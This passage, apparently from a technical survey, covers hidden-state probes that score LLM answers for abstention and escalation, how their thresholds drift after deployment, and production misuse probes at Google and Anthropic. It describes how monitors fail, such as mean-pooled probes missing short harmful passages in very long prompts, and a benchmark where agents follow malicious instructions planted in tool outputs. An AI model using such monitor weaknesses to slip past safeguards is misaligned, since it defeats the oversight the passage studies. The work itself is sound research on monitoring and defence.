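In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SABER, a system that scores an answer from memory and an answer based on a supplied document. They ran four open models (two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) on about 69,000 question-document pairs. Each model answered once with the document and once without, and the researchers graded both answers. The questions came from five datasets designed to create conflicts, so many of the documents contain false statements.

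SABER first reads the model's hidden state for the question alone. The model then writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the document, and rereads each one while judging whether it is reliable. During this second reading, SABER averages the hidden states over the reasoning. Two small neural networks use all of these hidden states to estimate the chance that each answer is correct. If both scores are below the threshold, SABER abstains. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the higher score.

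Zhu and colleagues compared SABER with prompts that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The best of these, Implicit-SCR, warns the model that the document may be untrustworthy and tells it to use its judgment. With an error penalty of 1, SABER at a threshold of 0.5 scored 38.5 to 43.9 points per 100 questions, depending on the model, and Implicit-SCR scored 7.6 to 25.4. The table shows the results recalculated with an error penalty of 3, with coverage, selective risk and utility per 100 questions in each cell.

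| Model | Implicit-SCR | SABER at 0.5 | SABER at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60%, 29%, −9 | 65%, 16%, 23 | 55%, 12%, 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82%, 39%, −44 | 59%, 13%, 28 | 48%, 8%, 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71%, 42%, −48 | 59%, 17%, 18 | 48%, 12%, 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 73%, 45%, −58 | 60%, 17%, 19 | 47%, 10%, 28 |

With this penalty for errors, every method in the abstention comparison except SABER got more than 25% of its answers wrong and so did worse than always abstaining. SABER had positive utility for all four models. A threshold of 0.75, the break-even probability for calibrated scores, came within 1.5 points of the best of the 19 thresholds tested.

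The comparison favours SABER in one respect, because SABER learned from about 55,000 labelled examples from the same datasets, while the prompts used none. The abstention test shows that SABER is much better than asking the model to abstain. But it leaves out simple scores with an adjustable threshold, such as token probabilities, so it doesn't show how much of SABER's advantage a simpler score would achieve.

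Tests that removed parts of SABER support scoring again after retrieval. Using hidden states from the reasoning instead of the question alone raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average. The gain was 13.4 points on questions where only the answer from memory or only the answer from the document was right, with the two cases weighted equally. The question's hidden state can't show whether a particular document is misleading, because the model hasn't read the document yet.

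SABER was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Zhu and colleagues left one dataset, ConflictBank, out of the training data, SABER's accuracy on it with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.7% to 54.3% when it had to answer every question. Simply following the document would have given 69.4%. Leaving the other datasets out of training lowered accuracy on them by at most 9.7 points, and often by much less.

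SABER doesn't save any retrieval, because it starts with the document already supplied. It also needs six chains of reasoning of up to 256 tokens each, and six further passes to judge them. That may be acceptable for a legal or medical question, but it takes far more computation than a linear probe.

### Passing the question to a stronger model

The same equations apply to escalation, with r as the stronger model's chance of being right. r should be measured on the questions the stronger model will receive, because questions that are hard for the small model tend to be hard for the large one too. Suppose a stronger model gets 85% of the running example's 1,000 questions right, including 98% of the 550 in the top two bands. It gets only 311 of the other 450 right, or 69%. With an error cost of 3, releasing all 450 answers would lose about 0.24 points per escalated question, before counting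 the cost of running the stronger model. The system also needs to score the stronger model's answers, and a probe trained on the small model won't work on the large model's hidden states.

Selective escalation can still save a lot of compute. If the stronger model uses ten times as much compute per question, escalating those 450 questions uses an average of 5.05 small-model answers' worth of compute per question when the probe decides before generation, and 5.5 when it decides afterwards. Sending every question to the stronger model uses 10. Selective escalation of this kind is called a cascade, and Google's researchers also use one with misuse probes for Gemini.

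Bhatnagar and colleagues designed their detector, DRIFT, for this kind of routing. It reads the model's hidden states for the question at a middle layer while the model starts to answer. If the estimated risk is low, the user gets the answer with no added delay. Otherwise, the system stops the answer and sends the question to a stronger model, a longer reasoning process or a retrieval system. The delay before the switch is shorter than the time it takes to generate one token, but the user still has to wait for the slower system.

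DRIFT had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 across three models and four datasets when it used only the question. This is accurate enough to make routing plausible, but Bhatnagar and colleagues report no experiment in which a stronger system answers the doubtful questions, so their claim that routing improves correctness without slowing responses is untested.

They did measure accuracy when the system withholds those questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, they report that accuracy rises from 85.7% on all questions to 91.6% when the system answers only the safest 80%, and to 95.6% when it answers the safest 60%. But they also report that the same model got only 56.7% of its TriviaQA answers right. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking could reach only 94.5% (0.567/0.6) when the system answers 60% of the questions. The two sets of figures can't describe the same answers, so a developer shouldn't use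 this accuracy curve to predict how many questions a router would escalate.

DRIFT's ranking carried over fairly well between datasets. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, using the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer included. They suggest that developers can train one detector and use it on varied questions without retraining. That may be true of the ranking, but the threshold may still need to be adjusted for each dataset. The model's accuracy ranged from 31% to 57% across the four datasets, so a threshold that escalates the right share of questions on one could escalate far too many or too few on another.

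## Checking the threshold after deployment

A threshold that meets its error target on held-out questions can miss that target after release for three reasons. Users may ask different kinds of questions, the model may get a larger share of questions wrong, or the developer may change the model whose hidden states the probe reads. These changes often happen together, but each needs a different fix.

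### When the model gets more answers wrong

In the simplest case, the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, but the model gives more wrong answers. In the running example, with the threshold at the bottom of band 2, the system releases 516 of the 700 correct answers (73.7%) and 34 of the 300 wrong ones (11.3%). Suppose these two shares stay the same while the model's error rate rises from 30% to 50%. Out of 1,000 answers, the system now releases about 369 correct and 57 wrong, so selective risk rises from 6.2% to 13.3%, while AUROC stays at 0.88.

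In general,

risk = ef / (ef + (1 − e)g),

where e is the model's error rate, f the share of wrong answers released and g the share of correct answers released.

The scores also stop being calibrated, because each band now contains a smaller share of correct answers.

| Score band | Share correct when 30% of answers are wrong | Share correct when 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 93% |
| 2 | 90% | 79% |
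| 3 | 65% | 44% |
| 4 | 30% | 16% |
| 5 | 9% | 4% |

A developer who knows the new error rate can correct the scores. The odds of a correct answer were 70 to 30 and are now 50 to 50, so the developer multiplies the odds for every score by 30/70, or 0.43. In band 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79%. With a penalty of 3 for an error and none for abstaining, the break-even probability is still 0.75, but an answer now reaches it only with an old score of at least 0.875. Band 2 still qualifies. But a developer who has promised an error rate of at most 10% has to withhold about two thirds of the answers in band 2.

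The developer can sometimes estimate the new error rate without grading anything. Coverage in the example falls from 55% to 42.5%, and if f and g haven't changed,

e = (g − coverage) / (g − f) = (0.737 − 0.425) / (0.737 − 0.113) = 0.5.

The average calibrated score is a worse guide because each score still reflects the old mix of correct and incorrect answers. The average falls only from 0.70 to 0.61, although just half the answers are now correct. Expectation–maximisation (EM) takes 0.61 as a first estimate of the share of correct answers, uses it to correct the scores, averages them again and repeats until the estimate settles, here at 0.5.

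*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested EM on text classifiers. For most systems, recalibrating the scores and then applying EM gave the lowest calibration error after the mix of classes changed. EM worked less well on distorted scores. In a test with 150 classes, the error in the estimated class shares was 0.069 with calibrated scores, 0.093 with underconfident ones, and 0.355 without any correction.

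All these estimates assume that f and g are unchanged. Harder questions may also raise the probe's scores for wrong answers, and coverage can fall for other reasons, so a developer should check the estimates against graded answers.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows how a change in the error rate affects a probe that estimates whether a response contains anything the retrieved documents don't support. Across six models, 34.9% of the test responses contained unsupported content, and the default threshold of 0.5 worked almost as well as the best possible one. But on the two models with rates near 10%, the best probe's F1 fell from 0.76 to about 0.40.

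Much of that fall may come from the error rate alone. A probe that catches 79% of unsupported responses and wrongly flags 15% of supported ones has an F1 of 0.76 when 34.9% of responses are unsupported, but only 0.50 when 10% are. *HalluScan* (2026), which compared six detection methods, also found that the error rate largely determined whether a threshold chosen on one subject worked on others. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many hallucinations gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such subjects and 0.06 on commonsense questions. The 0.06 is imprecise because only 5 of the 200 commonsense answers contained hallucinations.

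### When users ask different questions

New kinds of questions can also weaken the ranking, because a probe may have learned features that signal errors only in its training data. Tests of probes for correctness and hallucination have produced different results on how serious this is.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* transferred correctness probes between three question sets without refitting them, and compared their accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points before the transfer and 15.2 after it, keeping 81% of their margin. The transferred probes for Qwen and Gemma did worse than the baseline on average.

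Other papers report a similar range of performance losses. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports average falls in AUROC of 8.6% to 11.7% for three detectors on unfamiliar datasets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that neither its own method nor a standard linear probe transferred reliably between three question-answering datasets. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), linear probes and more complex detectors both performed close to random outside their training data.

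*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that hallucinated and accurate answers differ mainly in their average hidden state, but that the direction of this difference changes with the subject area. A probe therefore needs new training data for each new area, although a simple linear probe may need only a small amount.

Probes can sometimes detect types of error they weren't trained on. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls, such as a call with a missing parameter. When they tested the probes on types of error left out of training, the AUROC was still above 0.75 for many of the models. They had only 750 calls per model, so some error types had few examples.

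A threshold may stop working after deployment even if the scores still rank answers well. The trained scorer from Terven and colleagues ranked answers to Natural Questions better than the model's raw confidence did, but its utility was negative when it was calibrated on another dataset.

A threshold certified before deployment can still exceed its error limit when the data shifts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) took thresholds certified for a 10% error limit and tested them on nine kinds of shifted data, with three runs of each. With a small Qwen3 model, a threshold on the highest class probability exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests, and one on a learned uncertainty score exceeded it in 5. Neither score came from a hidden-state probe. The failures probably occurred because the tasks had different numbers of answer options, which changes what a given probability means.

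*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used a probe to predict when a robot would fail, and certified that at least a target share of alarms would be genuine. This held on familiar tasks in every run that produced a threshold, but on new tasks it held in 70% to 100% of runs, depending on the target.

Some thresholds carry over to new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one set of long factual answers kept the error rate broadly near its target on a second set. Both datasets test similar writing, which may have made the transfer easier.

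### An audit of alarms for agents

Thresholds for activation monitors on agents can fail in a similar way, even when the model stays the same. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain malicious instructions. An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. The monitors scored the agent's first request after it read the instructions, to predict whether the agent would follow them. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the monitor.

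Gao set thresholds on 100 calibration cases, using a 95% confidence bound, to limit false alarms to 10%. On test cases with different user tasks, the false alarm rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases) for a monitor based on activations and 20.0% for one that also used the visible text. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the activation monitor would have had about a 0.2% chance of producing at least 14 false alarms, so the two sets probably differed.

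Another monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. It detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at its 5% setting and four at its 10% setting. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so its thresholds were stricter than the test cases required.

These results come from small samples. Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. There were only 38, so Gao classifies the evidence as insufficient. The AUROC is measured over single attempts and the detection rate over whole cases. Each case counts ten attempts, and false alarms add up over them, so the false-alarm target is harder to meet than for an agent that runs once. The AgentDojo test covered one model and one type of attack.

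In a second test, with an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% threshold, so the procedure didn't return one. In two other settings, where the monitors predicted refusals or recognised high-stakes inputs, the 10% thresholds gave false-alarm rates of 8.7% and 2.0%. The audit therefore shows that a high AUROC and a correctly calculated bound don't guarantee that a threshold will work on new tasks, but it doesn't show that such thresholds usually fail.

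### When the model changes

A probe's weights and threshold depend on one model's hidden states, which an update can change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect in 16 public updates of open models. They trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced each model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. They tested two of the updates on two datasets and the rest on one, for 18 tests in total.

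| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 7, mostly from a base model to its instruction-tuned version | 9, between instruction-tuned releases or steps of post-training |
| Tests | 9 | 9 |
| False positive rate at least doubled | 8 | 2 |
| False positive rate fell by at least half | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 |

The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. With a newer release of the instruction-tuned Mistral, false positives fell to about a twentieth of their previous rate, but the share of harmful prompts detected also fell, from 74% to 37%. AUROC again hardly changed, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed both failures.

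The first phase looks much worse, but the type of update may not be the reason. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two phases, and they used a rule fixed in advance to choose the updates only in the second. Post-training steps that came after a model's first round of supervised fine-tuning caused little trouble. All four tested left the false positive rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its previous value.

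Even a short fine-tuning run can push the false positive rate far above its target. After 25 steps on safety data, a Mistral model's false positive rate was 21 times the target at the worst-affected layer, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Each figure comes from a single training run.

AUROC misses these failures because an update can raise or lower the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together. Shire and Kim's label-free check therefore looks at the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after the update. It treats each set of scores as a bell curve and compares the shares above the threshold T:

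estimated ratio = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where μ is the mean score, σ the standard deviation and Q(x) the share of a standard bell curve above x. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the update. For example, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean flags 1% of harmless prompts. If the update raises the mean by half an old standard deviation and widens the spread by 20%, the same threshold is only 1.52 new standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 6.4%.

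The check raises a warning when the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of first-phase updates and layers, it flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cases and clearing 88.6% of the rest.

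Comparing the two models' hidden states is a poor substitute for this check. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard similarity measure (maximum 1) was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false positive rate more than tripled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether an old probe still worked.

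The repair is to run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine first-phase tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection may not recover, however. In the test with the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

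The stored prompts must also resemble the ones that matter to users. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false positive rate rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often. Shire and Kim studied open models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger commercial models is unknown.

### Why correctness probes need new grades

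Re-setting a correctness probe's threshold after a model update requires new labels, because the old ones record whether the previous model's answers were right, and the new model may answer differently. A guardrail threshold can be re-set with the old labels, since a harmless prompt is still harmless after an update. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts the answers that post-training turns from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because average accuracy shows neither. If an update corrects 100 of 1,000 answers and introduces errors in another 100, accuracy stays the same but 200 of the old labels are wrong.

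Copying the label-free repair could even increase selective risk, the error rate among the questions the model answers. Suppose an update raises the overall error rate in the running example from 30% to 50%, and the developer lowers the threshold to restore coverage to 55%. Selective risk rises to 23%, whereas it would be 13.3% if the developer left the threshold alone.

Few studies directly test correctness probes across model updates. Shire and Kim describe an unpublished study of probes that predict the errors of vision-language models. It found that post-training mostly moved all the scores up or down together, so the rankings held but the calibration drifted. It also showed that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can be calibrated for every update. This is the closest available evidence, and it supports grading new answers and using them to reset the threshold.

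In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truthfulness probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B classified statements about cities with 95.8% accuracy on the instruction-tuned version. A probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself reached 95.9%. This tests only part of the problem, because the statements were fixed and their labels can't change with the model.

The position a probe reads from may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how models represent the authorship of a text. Post-training hardly changed what probes could read from the text itself, but it reorganised the information at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even newly trained probes did worse there on at least one set of texts. Many correctness probes read the last token of the prompt, so model updates may affect them more than they affect probes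 that read a passage.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), the AUROC for detecting a particular arithmetic error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 over 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning, while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. This suggests that training preserves the information used to detect the error, but a stable AUROC doesn't show that a fixed threshold would still work.

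A developer may want to refit the probe even if the old one still works. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that truth probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of the number of labels.

Another option is to have the probe read a separate model that never changes. In Rathmayr and colleagues' setup, a fixed "observer" model reads the documents, the question and the finished response, and the probe reads the observer's hidden states. They estimate that leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowers AUROC by about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues found a similar loss, typically 0.02 to 0.04, when their hallucination probes read text from other models.

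The observer adds a forward pass, which took 60 milliseconds for the smallest one tested, and it can score only a finished response. The threshold still needs checking when the answering model changes, because the new model may have a different error rate. The observer also has to run exactly as it did in training. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used a different numerical precision, AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. Developers should therefore treat compressing a model to save memory as a model update.

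### A monitoring routine

For every question, the system should log the score before the sigmoid, the threshold, the action taken, the answer and any documents used. It should also log the numerical precision and the versions of the model, probe and prompt template. Without these details, the developer can't tell whether a change in the scores came from the users or the software.

The developer should also keep the held-out questions with their answers and scores. Each day, the system can run about 100 of them through the model again. It should reuse the stored answers, because generating new ones would add sampling noise. If the scores change by more than rounding differences, something in the model or software has changed.

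Coverage and the distribution of scores are easy to check every week, overall and by topic. With 10,000 questions a week, chance alone will rarely move coverage by more than one percentage point. A larger change is a reason to grade more answers. Errors can also increase while coverage stays stable, because wrong answers on a new topic can get high scores.

The developer can tell whether the error rate has changed only by grading answers. Suppose the expected selective risk is 6.2%, and each week the developer grades a random sample of 200 released answers and investigates if at least 19 are wrong. If the risk hasn't changed, the developer will investigate needlessly in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If the risk has risen to 13.3%, the weekly sample will trigger an investigation about 96% of the time.

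A smaller rise takes longer to detect. If the risk rises to 9%, the weekly rule detects it less than half the time. Over four weeks, the developer has 800 graded answers and can investigate if at least 62 are wrong, which detects the same rise about 90% of the time. Small but important groups may need separate samples, and the audit of withheld answers has to continue alongside these checks.

When a check fails, the developer can switch to a stricter threshold while looking for the cause. The next step is to grade about 300 answers, including withheld ones, sampled from the full range of scores. If about 210 are right and 90 wrong, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so a fall to 0.82 would be hard to explain by chance.

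| What changed | Scores on stored questions and answers | New graded answers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Same | More errors at each score, similar AUROC | Recalibrate and re-set the threshold |
| Kind of question | Same | Lower AUROC, or many errors in one topic | Refit with answers from the new topic, or abstain on it until there are enough |
| Model or software | Different | AUROC may be the same or lower | Grade the new answers, re-set the threshold, and refit if AUROC has fallen |

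The developer should make the last of these checks before releasing an update. The new model answers the stored questions, and graders mark the answers that differ from the old ones. Many short factual answers may be identical and can keep their labels if the facts haven't changed. If there isn't time to grade the rest, keeping the old model in service is safer than assuming the old threshold still works.

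A refitted probe always needs a new threshold, because its scores have a different scale. The developer should compare the old and refitted probes on graded answers that neither was trained on, with each probe's threshold set to give the coverage the product uses. If the refitted probe doesn't have a lower selective risk, resetting the old probe's threshold is enough.

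## What developers report about probes in production

The best-documented probes in production flag possible misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, rather than incorrect factual answers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described how they set thresholds for these probes, which is useful to anyone who runs a probe on a large volume of traffic. But success at flagging misuse isn't evidence that probes can identify incorrect answers.

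Misuse probes give risk scores, so the system acts when the score is above the threshold. The figures below are the developers' own.

### How Google weights the errors

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They write that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates they report come from test sets, not live traffic.

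Attack requests are rare, and many harmless prompts about security or programming resemble them. The researchers therefore give each kind of error a weight:

- flagging an ordinary prompt: 50
- missing an attack: 5
- flagging a harmless look-alike, such as a question about a past data breach: 2.

They choose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of the error rates on validation data. Those data contain no look-alikes, so the weight of 2 affects only the test score, and the threshold minimises

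(50 × share of ordinary prompts flagged + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55.

Suppose one threshold flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of attacks, while a looser one flags 1% and misses 6%. The weighted errors are 1.36% and 1.45%, so the stricter threshold is better. Loosening the threshold lowers the weighted error only if each extra percentage point of ordinary prompts flagged reduces missed attacks by more than ten percentage points.

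Google's weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts are far more common than attacks, so the weights don't imply that one false flag is ten times as bad as one missed attack. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million prompts, flagging another 1% of the ordinary ones adds about 10,000 false flags, while catching another 10% of the attacks stops 10. These two changes balance at Google's weights, so catching one more attack justifies up to 1,000 more false flags.

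A developer can't copy the weights to question answering, where errors are much more common. In the running example, 700 of 1,000 answers are correct. Withholding another 1% of the correct answers loses 7 of them, while withholding another 10% of the 300 wrong answers avoids 30 errors. If the developer treats these two changes as equal, avoiding an error counts for less than a quarter as much as keeping a correct answer.

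The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. The table shows results for the probe they chose for further experiments.

| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short look-alikes flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

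Part of the difference may come from training. The researchers trained each probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, so changing the weight may also have changed which version they kept.

These separate rates are a better guide than the combined test error. The paper reports a combined error of 2.64% for the selected probe at the higher weight, but applying its stated weights to its printed rates for the nine test sets gives about 4.2%.

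### Different data for validation and testing

The researchers deliberately used different kinds of prompts to set the threshold and to test it. They trained the probes on ordinary traffic from one Google product, then took the validation and test prompts from another. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, while all of the ordinary short prompts in the test did.

The statistical bounds described earlier depend on calibration data that resemble future traffic, but testing a threshold on different data can show how badly it might fail when the traffic changes.

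The largest failures occurred on long prompts, which the researchers left out of both the main training and validation data. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three ways of turning scores for individual tokens into one score for the prompt.

| How the probe combines tokens | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
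|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens (linear probe) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Highest single-token scores, added over 20 parts of the probe | 1.1% | 82% | 10% | 0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

Taking the mean of the token scores fails on very long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly changes it. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The mean is 1.4 in a 500-token prompt but about −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

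Taking the highest score has the opposite problem, because false alarms add up over a long prompt. The second probe flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of long ones. The selected probe reduces both problems by averaging over ten tokens at a time, with more weight on the tokens it scores as most relevant, then taking the highest average.

A probe trained on long prompts had about the same combined error as the best probes trained only on short prompts, but cost 22 times as much to train. Probe design mattered more than repeated training. In typical training runs, the combined test error was 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design, while choosing the best of 100 runs typically reduced the error by only 0.3 points.

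A similar problem may arise if a developer trains a correctness probe on short questions and then adds long retrieved documents to the prompt. Reading only the last token avoids averaging over the documents, but the developer still needs to test the threshold at the prompt lengths the product will use.

### Google's cascade

The Google DeepMind researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds, like those used earlier for retrieval. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompt.

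The researchers choose the two thresholds separately rather than placing them at equal distances from the probe's usual cut-off. A mistake at the low end misses an attack, while one at the high end flags a harmless prompt. Because these mistakes have different weights, the best range of scores for sending prompts to the language model needn't be symmetrical.

The best version had a lower combined error than either the probe or the language model alone. It sent 8% of prompts to the language model according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix describing the same setting. If those prompts are of average length, the cascade needs about a twelfth (at 8%) or a thirtieth (at 3%) of the computation of running Flash on every prompt.

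The improvement in accuracy is less certain. The confidence intervals for most of the settings overlap, and the researchers compared the settings on the test data. They consider using the test data this way harmless because they varied only one quantity, but the lowest error may still be partly luck.

### Anthropic's first stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In every exchange, a linear probe reads the model's activations on the user's prompt and the model's response. If the probe score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange.

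The final decision uses both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are the scores before the sigmoid. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a final threshold of 0, the system would let this exchange continue even though the probe flagged it as suspicious.

In traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If the probe had made the final decision at the same threshold, it would have flagged about 110 times as many.

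This is why escalation permits a lower first threshold. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation, whereas an attack that scores below the threshold never reaches the second stage. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 94%. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly all attacks, and the final one high enough to avoid disturbing harmless users.

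The system saves compute because its first stage uses almost none. An earlier version of Anthropic's system used a small language model for the first stage, which took about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its average compute per exchange was therefore 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a full second-stage check. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% escalation, the average falls to 0.055, which agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

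By one estimate, a linear probe that reads every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Scoring a response as Claude writes it

Anthropic's probe has to score a response before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one. If training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to give their shared opening an intermediate risk score, although nothing in it is harmful yet.

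Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight during training to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. The probe can then score a harmless opening low without much penalty, even if the exchange later becomes harmful. But it receives a large penalty for confidently scoring any token in a harmless exchange as harmful, because one flag is enough to stop the response.

They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so a single high score is less likely to cause a false alarm. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards, both changes together worked better than either alone. A developer could try the same changes with a probe for invented names and dates while a model writes.

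The second classifier also improves on the probe's accuracy. Its errors overlapped less with the probe's than with those of another language-model classifier, so combining it with the probe worked better than combining the two classifiers. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so the flag rate could be much higher among scientists even when the overall rate is low.

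### What the 0.05% measures

Anthropic's public summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries during "one month of deployment". The paper defines the flag rate as the proportion of queries refused, but it calls the month a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it. The flags were therefore probably only logged, although the two accounts leave some doubt.

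Blocked users may rephrase a request and try again, so one harmless conversation could produce several flags. A month of logging wouldn't reveal this.

The paper also gives the 0.05% as a share of production traffic, so it may include some real attempts at misuse. The figure is better read as an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate for harmless queries than as a measurement of that rate.

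Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its original system, a drop of 87%. The paper also makes a closer comparison that includes a newer version of that design.

| System | Computation relative to the previous generation | Flags per 100,000 production queries |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 73 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 38 |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 36 |
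| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 50 |

On these figures, the new system flags about a third fewer queries than the previous generation, but more than the cascade without a probe. The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in traffic may explain some of this variation. The clearest benefit of the probe is therefore reduced computation. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The table's figures give a similar result, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

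The figures also show how much a flag rate can change between a calibration set and live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production those systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. The lower rates favoured users, but a threshold that is stricter than intended can also miss more attacks.

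Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested versions of Anthropic's system for weaknesses, but Anthropic itself measured the flag rates and costs.

### Later uses in Claude models

Anthropic has since used probes to look for cyber misuse as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 announced new protections, including "efficient probes for faster detection". Anthropic wrote that it might also block malicious traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this could interfere with legitimate security research.

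In April 2026, Anthropic gave more detail in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to vetted partners. Probes monitored three kinds of use: those that are almost always harmful, such as writing computer worms; high-risk uses with some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits; and common security work with some potential for harm, such as finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose not to block any of these uses, so that trusted defenders could use the model. For general-release models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block the first kind and, in many or most cases, the second.

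A correctness probe could support the same kind of policy. For example, the system might show a doubtful answer to a doctor with a warning but withhold it from a patient.

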